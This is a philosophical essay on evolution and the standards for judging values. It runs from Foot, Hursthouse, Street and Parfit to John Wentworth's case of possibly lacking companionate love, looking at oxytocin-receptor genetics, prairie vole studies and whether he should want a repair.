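Rosalind Hursthouse, who develops a view like Foot's in *On Virtue Ethics* (1999), accepts much of this. She thinks we judge social animals by how well their features serve four ends: the individual's survival, the continuance of the species, the enjoyment and freedom from pain characteristic of that species, and the working of the group. The same ends matter in judging people. But she thinks the characteristic human way of living is to do what we can rightly see reason to do, so people who ask why they should follow their species are doing something characteristically human. Their biology doesn't settle how they should live in the way an ordinary wolf's does.

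Hursthouse thinks that people examine their ethical beliefs from within, a few at a time, as sailors might replace the planks of a ship at sea, so she does not expect to convert the swindler from an ethically neutral starting point. Facts about human beings still count. If kindness regularly wrecked the lives of kind people and everyone near them, that would be evidence that it was not a virtue. This is a good account of how a kind person could check that her upbringing had not left her with mistaken ethical beliefs. But it gives up the idea that membership of a species has authority by itself. If the swindler should be kind, it is because there are good reasons to be kind, which we have to find by ethical argument.

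By 2001, Foot had a bolder reply of her own. She no longer thought that we could first say what makes a choice rational and then ask whether acting morally is rational. She asked why rationality would matter so much if it allowed people to pursue disgraceful aims. In her view, someone who sees that a child is in danger and does not count this as a reason to help is both reasoning and acting badly.

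*Foot's Grammar of Goodness* argues that what is good *for* a living thing can't be separated from what makes it good *as* a thing of its kind. If so, the swindler is worse off for being unkind, however contented he feels, and has a self-interested reason to change. This is easy to believe about a lonely man who has no idea what friendship is like, but harder to believe about a man who has thought carefully about friendship and prefers money, unless we already think that friendship is worth more. If we think it would be worth more even if everyone preferred money, we are relying on moral realism.

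### Street's Darwinian dilemma

A realist can say that the swindler's values are mistaken regardless of where he got them. But the realist's opinions also have a history, and Hanson's warning to Callard was that selection would have shaped any concept of the good that people use to judge their impulses. The philosopher Sharon Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, turned this kind of worry into an argument against realism:

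1. If realism is true, some things are good or bad, or give us reasons, independently of everything that anyone values or would value after reflection.
2. Natural selection has greatly influenced what people value.
3. Either this influence is related to the independent truths or it isn't.
4. If it isn't, most of our value judgements are probably false.
5. If it is, selection must have favoured ancestors who could grasp those truths, and this is a poor scientific explanation.
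6. So realists can't give an acceptable account of how our values came about.

Premise 1 sets a strict standard. On Railton's theory, what is good for a woman is what she would want herself to want if she were fully informed. Street counts this theory as anti-realist because what is good for the woman would change if her attitudes changed enough.

To support premise 2, Street asks us to compare the judgements people make with others they could have made. People nearly everywhere think their children's survival matters and that they should return a favour. Hardly anyone thinks that we owe more to strangers than to our own children, or that someone's kindness is a reason to punish them. Creatures with these last two views would have left few descendants. Chimpanzees also seem to feel drawn to help others who have groomed them or shared food with them.

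She claims only that if our basic tendencies had been like those of lions or bees, our considered opinions would have been very different too. She does not claim that there are genes for moral opinions. Selection acted on simpler tendencies, such as a bird's pull towards feeding its chicks, long before anyone could put a judgement into words, and people can reject a tendency once they notice it. She admits that her argument depends on the evolutionary facts being roughly as she supposes.

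To explain premise 4, Street compares relying on evolved values to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat, which would arrive only by luck. One objection is that people can reflect on their values and correct them. Street replies that we can only test a value against other values. If selection distorted nearly all of them, then most of the values we test with are distorted too, like dirty water used to wash dirty plates.

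This branch of the argument returns to the claim that everyone's values are faulty, but for the opposite reason. In the earlier version, the fault was that people care about things that do not spread their genes, whereas here it would be that their values follow reproductive success too closely.

Premise 5 concerns the philosopher Derek Parfit's suggestion that selection may have favoured human beings for their ability to respond to reasons, just as it favoured cheetahs for their speed. Street calls this the tracking account and prefers what she calls the adaptive link account. On her account, judging that you should look after your children works rather like the reflex that pulls a hand from a hot pan. The judgement connects a situation with a useful response, and would do so whether or not it was true. Parents who made this judgement looked after their children, so more of their children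 survived.

She prefers the adaptive link account for three reasons. First, it is simpler, because it explains the same facts without moral truths. Second, it is clearer. We can see why an animal benefits from noticing a fire or a predator, but most animals would gain nothing from detecting very low-frequency radio waves, and nobody has explained why independent moral truths should be more like fires. Third, it explains more. People tend to treat outsiders worse than members of their own group, and many of us now think this is wrong. The tendency makes sense if our ancestors benefited from favouring relatives and people likely to help them in return, but not if it comes from an ability to perceive moral truth.

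### How realists reply

Some realists defend the tracking account itself. In *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, Artiga (2015) argues that the three main objections to it fail and that it is less implausible than most people assume. Realists who think moral facts are a kind of natural fact have the best chance of defending it. If being good were partly a matter of keeping people healthy, for example, it would be clear why our ancestors benefited from noticing it. Street answers that this only postpones the difficulty, because these realists must also explain how we came to know which natural facts are the moral ones.

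David Enoch's reply assumes that survival is generally good. If so, selection led our ancestors towards many true moral beliefs by making them value whatever helped them survive, even if they never perceived any moral truths. Street objects that this assumption is one of the judgements under suspicion. Creatures that had evolved to think suffering was wonderful could defend that belief in the same way.

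She also compares us to people holding lottery tickets. There are countless possible systems of value, and we have no independent reason to think ours is the winner. Realists can answer that we know each lottery ticket has the same chance, but we know nothing like this about values, so we need not assume that "agony is bad" and "purple things are a reason to scream" are equally likely to be true. This is a strong point against demanding that people prove their values from nothing, since nobody can prove that memory is reliable that way either. But it leaves realists relying on their own convictions, which is less reassuring where thoughtful people disagree.

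Part of the dispute is about the word "realism". Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, says that he loves cold showers while others hate them, and that neither desire is irrational. So whether a sensation is bad for someone can depend on whether they dislike it. Under Street's definition, realist truths must be independent of attitudes, including such dislikes. A realist could instead require only that the truths be independent of people's *beliefs* about value. A dog's agony would then be bad because of how it feels to the dog, even if every human believed otherwise.

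If Street's argument works, people who believe in independent moral truths have little reason to trust their judgements about them. The argument does not prove that there are no moral truths. It also gives no reason to go back to using genes as the standard, because on both of its branches what spreads genes and what is good are different things.

### The perfectly consistent torturer

Street's own view is a form of constructivism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011), constructivists hold that any truths about what we should do depend on what rational agents would agree to under certain conditions. Street holds that these truths depend on each person's point of view. Walden quotes her as saying that someone's reasons are a function of their "contingently given, evaluative starting points". On her view, people can still be wrong about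 what they should do, because they can fail to see what follows from their own values.

Street discusses a case, invented by the philosopher Allan Gibbard, that is difficult for views of this kind. Gibbard imagines a Caligula who wants above all to make other people suffer, knows all the facts, reasons perfectly and has no conflicting wishes. On Street's view, he has reason to torture people and no reason to stop. The same view implies that a man who walks past a drowning child has no reason to rescue the child if he would not care about the child even after reflection.

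Street accepts that such a Caligula would be making no mistake. A commenter on exapologist (2013) reports that part of her answer is to set aside our linguistic intuitions. It sounds wrong to say that Caligula "should" torture anyone, but we usually use "should" to recommend things, and nobody is recommending torture. We may also be thinking of an ordinary cruel man, who has doubts, loves a few people, and holds values that count against what he does. The imaginary Caligula has no such doubts, attachments or values. He would be more like an intelligent alien, and we would have excellent reasons to lock him up.

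Greif (2025), in *A Critique of Metaethical Constructivism*, argues that Street's theory is a kind of relativism and needs substantive assumptions about value. Street could accept that her theory is relativist and still deny that Caligula has overlooked anything. Realists think he has overlooked a reason, namely his victims' agony, but they disagree about whether he could fully understand this reason and remain unmoved. If he could, showing him the truth would not protect anyone. Otherwise, realists need to explain how learning a fact could give him a concern he never had.

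### Indifference to pain on Tuesdays

Parfit's best-known example of an irrational desire is one that harms only the man who has it. He cares about his future pains in the usual way, except that he never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. He would choose an agonising operation next Tuesday over a much less painful one on Wednesday. He knows that it will hurt more, that he will be the one suffering, and that Tuesday is only a name on a calendar. Hume's followers hold that a desire is open to rational criticism only if it involves a mistake in belief or reasoning about facts, so they can't call his preference irrational. Parfit thinks it is irrational because the fact that agony will come on a Tuesday is no reason to prefer it.

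He compares the man with two others who are less strange. One cares equally about every month of the coming year and half as much about later months. He would choose three weeks of pain in 13 months' time over two weeks in 11 months' time, because he counts the three weeks as one and a half. The other gives generously to flood victims within a mile of his home and nothing to people a quarter of a mile further away. Many of us care less about distant times and people, but these men draw a sharp line at an arbitrary point.

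This criticism does not apply to Caligula, whose aim doesn't depend on an arbitrary date or distance. It doesn't obviously apply to the swindler either. Parfit says that having no concern for others is deplorable but may not be irrational, and he leaves open whether reason requires us to care about their needs. So someone can agree with him that indifference to pain on future Tuesdays is irrational and still doubt that the swindler has made a mistake.

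In 2009 Street defended the Tuesday man. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) explains that she distinguishes two versions of him. The first version's concerns change at midnight, so on Tuesday he tries to escape what he arranged on Monday. The second, called Indy, remains indifferent all through Tuesday, like a monk who stays calm while walking on hot coals. Indy barely suffers from pain on Tuesdays, so it seems sensible for him to have his operations then.

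*Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* replies that Indy isn't really indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays, because he suffers so little on those days. Suppose he had to choose between moderate suffering on Wednesday and intense suffering on Tuesday, with a machine ensuring that he fully experienced Tuesday's suffering, perhaps by making him think it was Wednesday. If he chooses Wednesday, he cares about Tuesday's suffering after all. If he chooses Tuesday, he seems as irrational as Parfit said.

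This is a good reply to the defence of Indy, but an anti-realist could insist that even a man who chose Tuesday would only be very unlike us. The anti-realist can say more about Parfit's original case, because that man does care about pain on Tuesdays and can then condemn Monday's choice by his own standards. But on Monday he doesn't care what he will think on Tuesday. If his standards include only what he cares about when he chooses, he still makes no mistake.

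### Opposing the sadist

The critic who questioned Wentworth described a man who loves torturing animals, although everyone taught him that it is wrong. Wentworth replied that the man has practical reasons to hold back, such as keeping his friends. But that reason doesn't apply if he lives alone in a forest and nobody will find out. In the same discussion, another commenter asked more generally about people who gain by making others worse off. One answer was that most people don't like doing this. The commenter replied that many societies have thought conquest glorious and kept slaves. Even if most people do dislike harming others, that doesn't help with a man who enjoys it.

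If there is no moral truth, this man may have made no mistake, but other people can still oppose him. A walker who hears a dog screaming has a reason to take it away from him because she cares what happens to it. She can truthfully call him cruel and campaign for a law against what he does, without saying that his values are faulty. Similarly, when landowners set mantraps to catch poachers, people had reason to get rid of the traps because they worked as designed and closed on people's legs.

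Wentworth says that in a world where nearly everyone enjoys torturing animals, people should, by their own values, torture many of them. The walker can agree that this follows from their values and still want someone to stop them, because she cares about the animals' pain, and it would be just as bad for the animals there. But the people in that world could condemn her in the same way for spoiling their fun. Street describes two communities like this, each using "good" for what its own attitudes pick out. If nothing beyond those attitudes settles whose use is better, neither community can accuse the other of a mistake.

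Realists think this leaves out the most important fact, that the walker is right. Without that fact, she and the sadist merely want different things, and what happens to the dog depends on which of them gets their way. Realists also want the dog's pain to be a reason for the sadist to stop, whether or not he cares. *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026) makes a related point about the philosopher Timothy Williamson, who thinks realism about value is easy to establish given a wider theory of facts and knowledge. The paper agrees that it is easy in his sense but adds that realists have wanted more. It quotes Gibbard's phrase "conclusive to-be-doneness", for a property that would settle what to do.

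Realism also allows for a deeper doubt about our own values. An anti-realist who judges values by reflection can admit that we may one day be ashamed of how we treat farm animals. A realist can add that our treatment of them might be wrong even if no amount of reflection would make us ashamed of it. Some people find that possibility too remote to worry about, but others think it is part of taking morality seriously.

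Even moral realists do not need to call the sadist's values broken in the biologist's sense. In their view, his values would be mistaken even if every mechanism in his brain worked as natural selection shaped it to. If a genetic fault had left him unable to enjoy cruelty, a biologist could call this a malfunction, while a realist could still think it a good thing.

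## A test case: a man who may be unable to feel companionate love

John Wentworth suspects that a genetic fault has left him unable to feel companionate love, the lasting affection between couples, relatives and close friends. He does feel the excitement of a crush. When he reported his suspicion in November 2025, several readers told him he should want a repair. Whether they are right depends partly on whether anything is broken.

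### The evidence from his life and his genes

Many couples who seemed happy looked miserable to Wentworth, and he couldn't see what they got from being together. A reader suggested that he might not feel much companionate love and described its physical sensations, which Wentworth did not recognise. He remembered that the deaths of pets had not affected him in the usual way, and that he had wanted to leave his parents earlier than most children do. A former partner of ten years had sometimes wondered whether he felt love as other people do. But he winces when he sees someone in pain and feels bad when he inconveniences people, so he isn't generally callous.

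Researchers have linked the hormone oxytocin to the bonds between mothers and babies and between mates, so Wentworth had his genome sequenced and looked at the gene for the oxytocin receptor, the protein that lets cells respond to the hormone. One letter was missing about a tenth of the way along the gene. Cells read a gene three letters at a time, so a missing letter changes the groups that follow, just as THE BOY SAW OUR DOG becomes THE OYS AWO URD OG without the B. That copy of the gene almost certainly can't produce a working receptor.

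But people have two copies, and the letter is missing from only one of Wentworth's. By itself, this would leave him with about half the usual number of receptors, or more if his cells compensate, and he grants that a shortage of that size usually matters little. His other copy would have to be faulty too. He found several substitutions, where one letter has replaced another, and the protein-modelling program AlphaFold predicted that a couple of them were harmful. Standard sequencing cuts DNA into short pieces, however, and doesn't show which copy a change is on, so Wentworth had his parents sequenced. One parent had the deletion, as he expected, but both had the substitutions. The substitutions could therefore be on his other copy or on the one that was already broken. If they are on the broken one, his other copy is healthy.

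The parents' results show that the parent who passed on the deletion also has the substitutions. If both of Wentworth's copies are faulty, he inherited the deletion without the substitutions, so that parent's substitutions must be on the other copy (barring a rare exchange of DNA within the gene). The parent would then have the same two faulty copies as Wentworth, and should find it just as hard to feel companionate love. A commenter asked whether anyone had ever remarked that Wentworth's parents were unusual in this way. If the parent with the deletion loves people in the ordinary way, the genetic explanation is probably wrong.

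The substitutions may also be common and harmless. Wentworth asked an AI model whether he was comparing himself with an odd reference genome, and got the answer that the reference was a consensus. But the reference comes from a few volunteers, and ordinary people differ from it in many places. If one parent carries a variant, the chance that the other does too is about the same as the share of all people who carry it, whether that is 1 in 50 or half. Finding the same substitutions in both parents therefore suggests that they are common, whereas a variant that disabled an important receptor would probably be rare.

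A sequencing method that reads longer stretches of DNA could show which copy the substitutions are on, and Wentworth says he will try this next if he pursues the question. He and a couple of other people have also tried an oxytocin nasal spray, and none of them noticed anything dramatic. People with normal receptors usually describe the spray's effects as subtle, so we can learn almost nothing about him from this result.

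Wentworth is fairly confident that his oxytocin signalling is weak or absent, though he says he relies partly on his personal history. That history is reasonable evidence that he feels less companionate love than most people. The genetic evidence is weaker than he suggests, because it shows only one damaged copy of the gene.

### Voles without the receptor

Even two damaged copies might not explain a lack of love. Prairie voles are small rodents that form lasting pairs, and biologists long thought they needed oxytocin to do so. As *The prairie vole gut–brain–microbiota-axis* describes, infusing oxytocin into a female's brain makes her prefer a particular male to a stranger, and a drug that blocks the hormone prevents this.

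Berendzen, Sharma and colleagues tested the idea by editing the receptor gene itself (*Oxytocin receptor is not required for social attachment in prairie voles*, 2023). They bred three lines of voles with different mutations, one of which was a single extra letter that disrupts the rest of the gene in the same way as Wentworth's missing letter. In voles with two mutated copies, a radioactive compound that normally sticks to the receptor did not stick. Each vole lived with a normal partner of the opposite sex for a week and then chose between that partner and a stranger. Males and females from all three lines spent more time huddling with their partners than with the strangers. The voles also cared for their young, although mothers without the receptor raised fewer pups, and those pups weighed less.

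Berendzen and colleagues suggest that blocking the receptor with drugs had such a different effect because the drugs may also have acted on something else in the brain. Voles that lack the receptor from the start may also develop other ways to bond. Devanand Manoli, who helped to lead the research, favours an evolutionary explanation. *Fresh Questions About Oxytocin as the ‘Love Hormone’ Behind Pair Bonding* (Marks, 2023) quotes him as saying that such behaviours are too important to depend on a "single point of potential failure". If Wentworth has a faulty receptor, he has had it all his life, so voles born without the receptor are a better comparison for him than adult voles given a drug.

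Later work found that the receptor does matter, especially for friendship. Robert Sanders, of the University of California, Berkeley, describes experiments published in 2025 by the biologist Annaliese Beery, her student Alexis Black and their colleagues. Normal voles came to prefer a companion to a stranger after a day together, but voles without the receptor took up to a week. When the researchers put familiar pairs into a larger group, normal voles stayed near their companions at first, while those without the receptor mixed as if they had come alone. Normal females pressed a lever more often to reach a friend or a mate than to reach a stranger, but females without the receptor did so only for a mate. According to The Transmitter's *Oxytocin prompts prairie voles to oust outsiders, fortifying their friendships*, Beery concludes that voles need oxytocin more for particular relationships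 than for being sociable in general.

These results make it less likely that a faulty receptor alone would stop someone from forming attachments, but they can't show whether it would change how attachment feels. Wentworth stayed in a relationship for ten years, partly from inertia and partly because he expected it to become more rewarding, and he doesn't think he felt companionate love. Someone who saw only his behavior might have concluded that he did. Biologists have the same difficulty when they study attachment in voles by timing how long they huddle.

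### Wentworth's comparison with heroin

Suppose Wentworth is right about both the feeling and its cause, and a button would give him normal receptors. In *But You’d Like To Feel Companionate Love, Right? … Right?*, he says he would view the button much as he views a syringe of heroin. Trying it might be interesting as an experiment, but heroin often gives people something new to pursue, and they neglect what they cared about before.

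Wentworth thinks companionate love does this for two reasons. It is typically the strongest single influence on what people value, and most people can find it more easily than they can build a company or advance a field of research. Someone with such an easy source of satisfaction has less reason to attempt anything difficult. He admits this part of his argument is speculative. He doesn't advise anyone else to give up love, since people who lost it would become depressed, and he thinks losing it is importantly different from never having had it.

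Several readers thought Wentworth was judging love by its worst cases. One imagined someone refusing a pill that made people enjoy exercise, on the grounds that some athletes injure themselves or do nothing but train. Another knew many ambitious people whose partners shared or supported their ambitions. When Wentworth gave parenthood as an example of love taking over a life, the father of a nine-month-old replied that he cared about his other goals as much as ever, though he had less freedom to pursue them.

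The comparison with heroin is probably too strong, since billions of people feel companionate love and keep their jobs, hobbies and ambitions. But a more modest version of Wentworth's worry is hard to dismiss. People who love their families give them time and money they could have spent on something else, and a man who cares mainly about his research may reasonably see that as a loss.

### The standards behind the replies

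The commenter who argued that Wentworth's brain evolved to work with a normal receptor was relying on one candidate template for human values, the design that succeeded in ancestral environments. That design is at most evidence about what would benefit Wentworth, and it is weaker evidence if the rest of his brain developed unusually. Beery's colleagues found that the voles without receptors released less oxytocin, and from fewer sites, in a brain region important for social reward. If Wentworth's brain has adjusted similarly, giving him a normal receptor now would add a part that the rest of his brain has never worked with, rather than restore the typical design.

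Other readers told Wentworth that he can't know what he is missing. One compared companionate love to a pill with unknown effects. Refusing the pill out of caution would be rational, the reader said, but Wentworth couldn't claim that taking it went against his values until he knew what it did. This argument appeals to a reflective standard and is a fair objection to his confidence, but it doesn't establish that he would want the repair. A better-informed Wentworth might understand what love feels like and still prefer to spend his evenings on mathematics.

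The comparison with a person born without joy can rely on either of two standards. The reader who developed it most fully said that such a person already wants good experiences, and that joy would be a new way of having them. On this version, the person is mistaken by their own standards. The reader saw that the same reasoning seems to recommend heroin, and answered that heroin destroys too much else that people care about. But Wentworth and his critics disagree about whether companionate love would do the same to him.

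The comparison is also persuasive if the standard is human flourishing. We may think a life without joy is poor even if the person living it has no complaint, and Philippa Foot's account of natural goodness might support a similar judgement about love, because people depend so much on one another. Wentworth suspects that people who reply this way want their most precious values to be universal truths. One commenter added that even if there is a universal good, companionate love is unlikely to be part of it, because it seems peculiar to some human beings. A moral realist could reply that something can be good for human beings without being good for every possible mind. But the realist would still have to show that a life with friends, absorbing work and concern for others is worse for lacking this one feeling.

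Some replies rely only on what Wentworth already values. One reader thought that teams work better when their members care about one another, because they need less secrecy and are harder to corrupt. Another compared love to drinking at a party, where people relax because they know that everyone else has lowered their guard too. If so, companionate love might help Wentworth find and keep collaborators. In the second reader's comparison, a woman who loves Wentworth and knows that he can't love her back is like the only drunk guest at the party, so she might also have a good reason to want him to press the button.

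### The murder pill

A commenter who sympathised with Wentworth compared changing his receptor to taking a "murder-pill", except with love in place of murder. A murder-pill would make you want to kill people and enjoy doing it. If you took it, you would probably get more of what you wanted, since you could easily find people to kill. You would still refuse, because you would be deciding based on what you want now, and you don't want anybody killed.

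The example shows why people with definite aims tend to protect them. We judge possible futures by what we care about now, and a future self who wants something else will usually do less to further it. Soares refuses the offer in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* for the same reason, since the entity that replaced him would not care about what he values.

Suppose a man expects to finish ten research projects if he leaves his receptors alone and six if he repairs them. He now cares only about research, so he refuses the repair. After the repair, he would value his new relationships as highly as eight projects. He would then compare 6 + 8 = 14 with 10 and be glad that he had changed. But if he had been born with normal receptors and someone offered to remove them, he would make the same comparison and refuse, so in both cases he prefers to keep the values he starts with.

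Refusing is more obviously right with the murder pill than in Wentworth's case, because most of our horror is on behalf of the victims, and companionate love has none. If a pill made you love opera and you lost only an occasional evening to it, you might take the pill out of curiosity. Protecting your present values gives you a strong reason to refuse only when a new value would displace much of what you care about now, so Wentworth needs his claim about ambition as well as the general argument.

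People can also want to change. A selfish man may wish he cared more about others, so by his present values he has reason to take a pill that would make him care. Sebo and Paul (2019) ask whether someone who foresees a change in preferences should decide by present ones alone or defer in part to the later ones. Deferring completely would mean taking the murder pill. But giving later preferences no weight also seems wrong, at least when the change is coming anyway. A teenager who hates the idea of a pension will probably be old one day, so she should save something for then.

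### Choosing an experience one cannot imagine

Wentworth's decision is harder than this arithmetic suggests, because he can't be sure how much he would value love. In *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that people can't rationally decide whether to have a child by imagining what it would be like, because nobody can know that beforehand. In *Reply to Symposiasts* (2019), she describes a gap in our usual way of making decisions, where the value of the experience should go.

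Paul calls an experience transformative if it teaches you something you could not have learned otherwise and changes what matters to you. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* gives falling in love for the first time as an example. On Paul's view, Wentworth can't rationally refuse the repair based on how he imagines companionate love would feel. His critics can't settle whether he should accept it by describing their own feelings either, since they have never acquired the capacity for companionate love as adults.

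Many philosophers think we can know more in advance than Paul allows. *Expecting the Unexpected* argues that a new experience is often similar enough to familiar ones for us to estimate its value. Someone who has eaten red and green grapes can sensibly guess what a yellow one will be like. Wentworth has felt infatuation, and he says that cuddling sometimes makes him peaceful and protective, so companionate love may not be entirely new to him. But these similarities might also mislead him. A person who has been deaf from birth knows what vibrations feel like, but may have little idea what hearing a violin is like.

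He could rely on statistics instead, but the philosopher Sarah Moss points out that a group's overall rate can't simply be applied to someone who may belong to a subgroup with a different rate. Suppose half of mothers describe childbirth as miraculous, but only 10% of those who refuse an epidural do. A pregnant woman who hasn't decided whether to have an epidural can't conclude that she has an even chance of finding childbirth miraculous. Wentworth is in a worse position, because nearly all the people who praise love have had the capacity for it since childhood, and nobody has surveyed adults who acquired it through a repaired receptor.

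Paul's problem is less serious for Wentworth's main objection, which is about what love makes people do. Wentworth can see how his friends spend their time and money without knowing how they feel. But those friends grew up with companionate love, and someone who first felt it in middle age might handle it better or much worse.

### Why approval afterwards is weak evidence

Paul discusses an example on Oxford University Press's blog in which you have one chance to become a vampire. All your friends have done it, and they say they would "never go back", even if they could. Their enthusiasm is hard to interpret, because they may have discovered something wonderful, or becoming a vampire may make people like being vampires.

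Wentworth's approval after a repair would raise the same doubt. Suppose there is a 95% chance he would be glad of the repair if it was an improvement, by some standard other than his new feelings, and a 90% chance if it wasn't. If we started out thinking there was a 50% chance of an improvement, his approval would raise that only to about 51%. Regret would be more informative. It would lower the probability to a third, because he is twice as likely to regret the repair if it wasn't an improvement (10% against 5%). Many heroin users wish they had never tried the drug, even though it gives them every reason to approve of it, and this helps explain why their testimony counts for so much.

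If someone refuses companionate love before he has felt it, his refusal is also weak evidence about whether he would be better off with it. We would expect anyone who had never felt love to see little point in it either way. Wentworth's own case does show, as he argues, that a person without companionate love needn't want it.

A temporary repair would give him better evidence than either. If he could feel companionate love for a month and then return to his present state, he would have some memory of it to compare with what he values now. He might decide it was pleasant but not worth the time, or he might miss it. However, a month might be too short to become deeply attached to anyone. Missing it would also not be conclusive, since people who quit heroin can miss it too.

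### Whether the repair would add a capacity or replace a value

Some commenters thought the repair would leave Wentworth's values unchanged. One compared it to unblocking your nose and discovering that food tastes good. Another asked whether a man who has his first orgasm at forty has acquired a new value or found out what he wanted all along. Wentworth, by contrast, expects the repair to give him a new value that would compete with his old ones.

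Both descriptions are partly true. Repairing the receptor would at first give Wentworth only the capacity for companionate love, without love for any particular person. Christie and Chen (2017) argue in *Are sentiments subject to selection pressures?* that natural selection also operates at this level, on the emotional and cognitive capacities behind our sentiments. Wentworth's new values would come later, as he spent time with people. By his own test in *Human Values ≠ Goodness*, he would acquire one when the thought of a particular person's company began to appeal to him for its own sake.

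Gaining companionate love can change how someone lives more than regaining taste does. Someone who comes to love his sister wants her to be well and may move to another city when she falls ill, whereas a person whose nose clears enjoys the same dinners more and can go on living much as before. If the receptor does for people what it seems to do for voles, it would mainly affect whom Wentworth preferred to be with. He would then gain the capacity for companionate love and, through it, commitments to particular people that could compete with his work. Whether these commitments replaced his older values would depend on how strong they were and how he handled them, which neither he nor his critics can know in advance.

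In *A Self-Dialogue on The Value Proposition of Romantic Relationships*, Wentworth writes that when he is ashamed of something about himself, it is usually a shortcoming "by my own lights", and he wants to fix it. He doesn't regard his lack of companionate love as such a shortcoming. He could be wrong if feeling it would serve his other values better, but genetic sequencing couldn't show whether it would.
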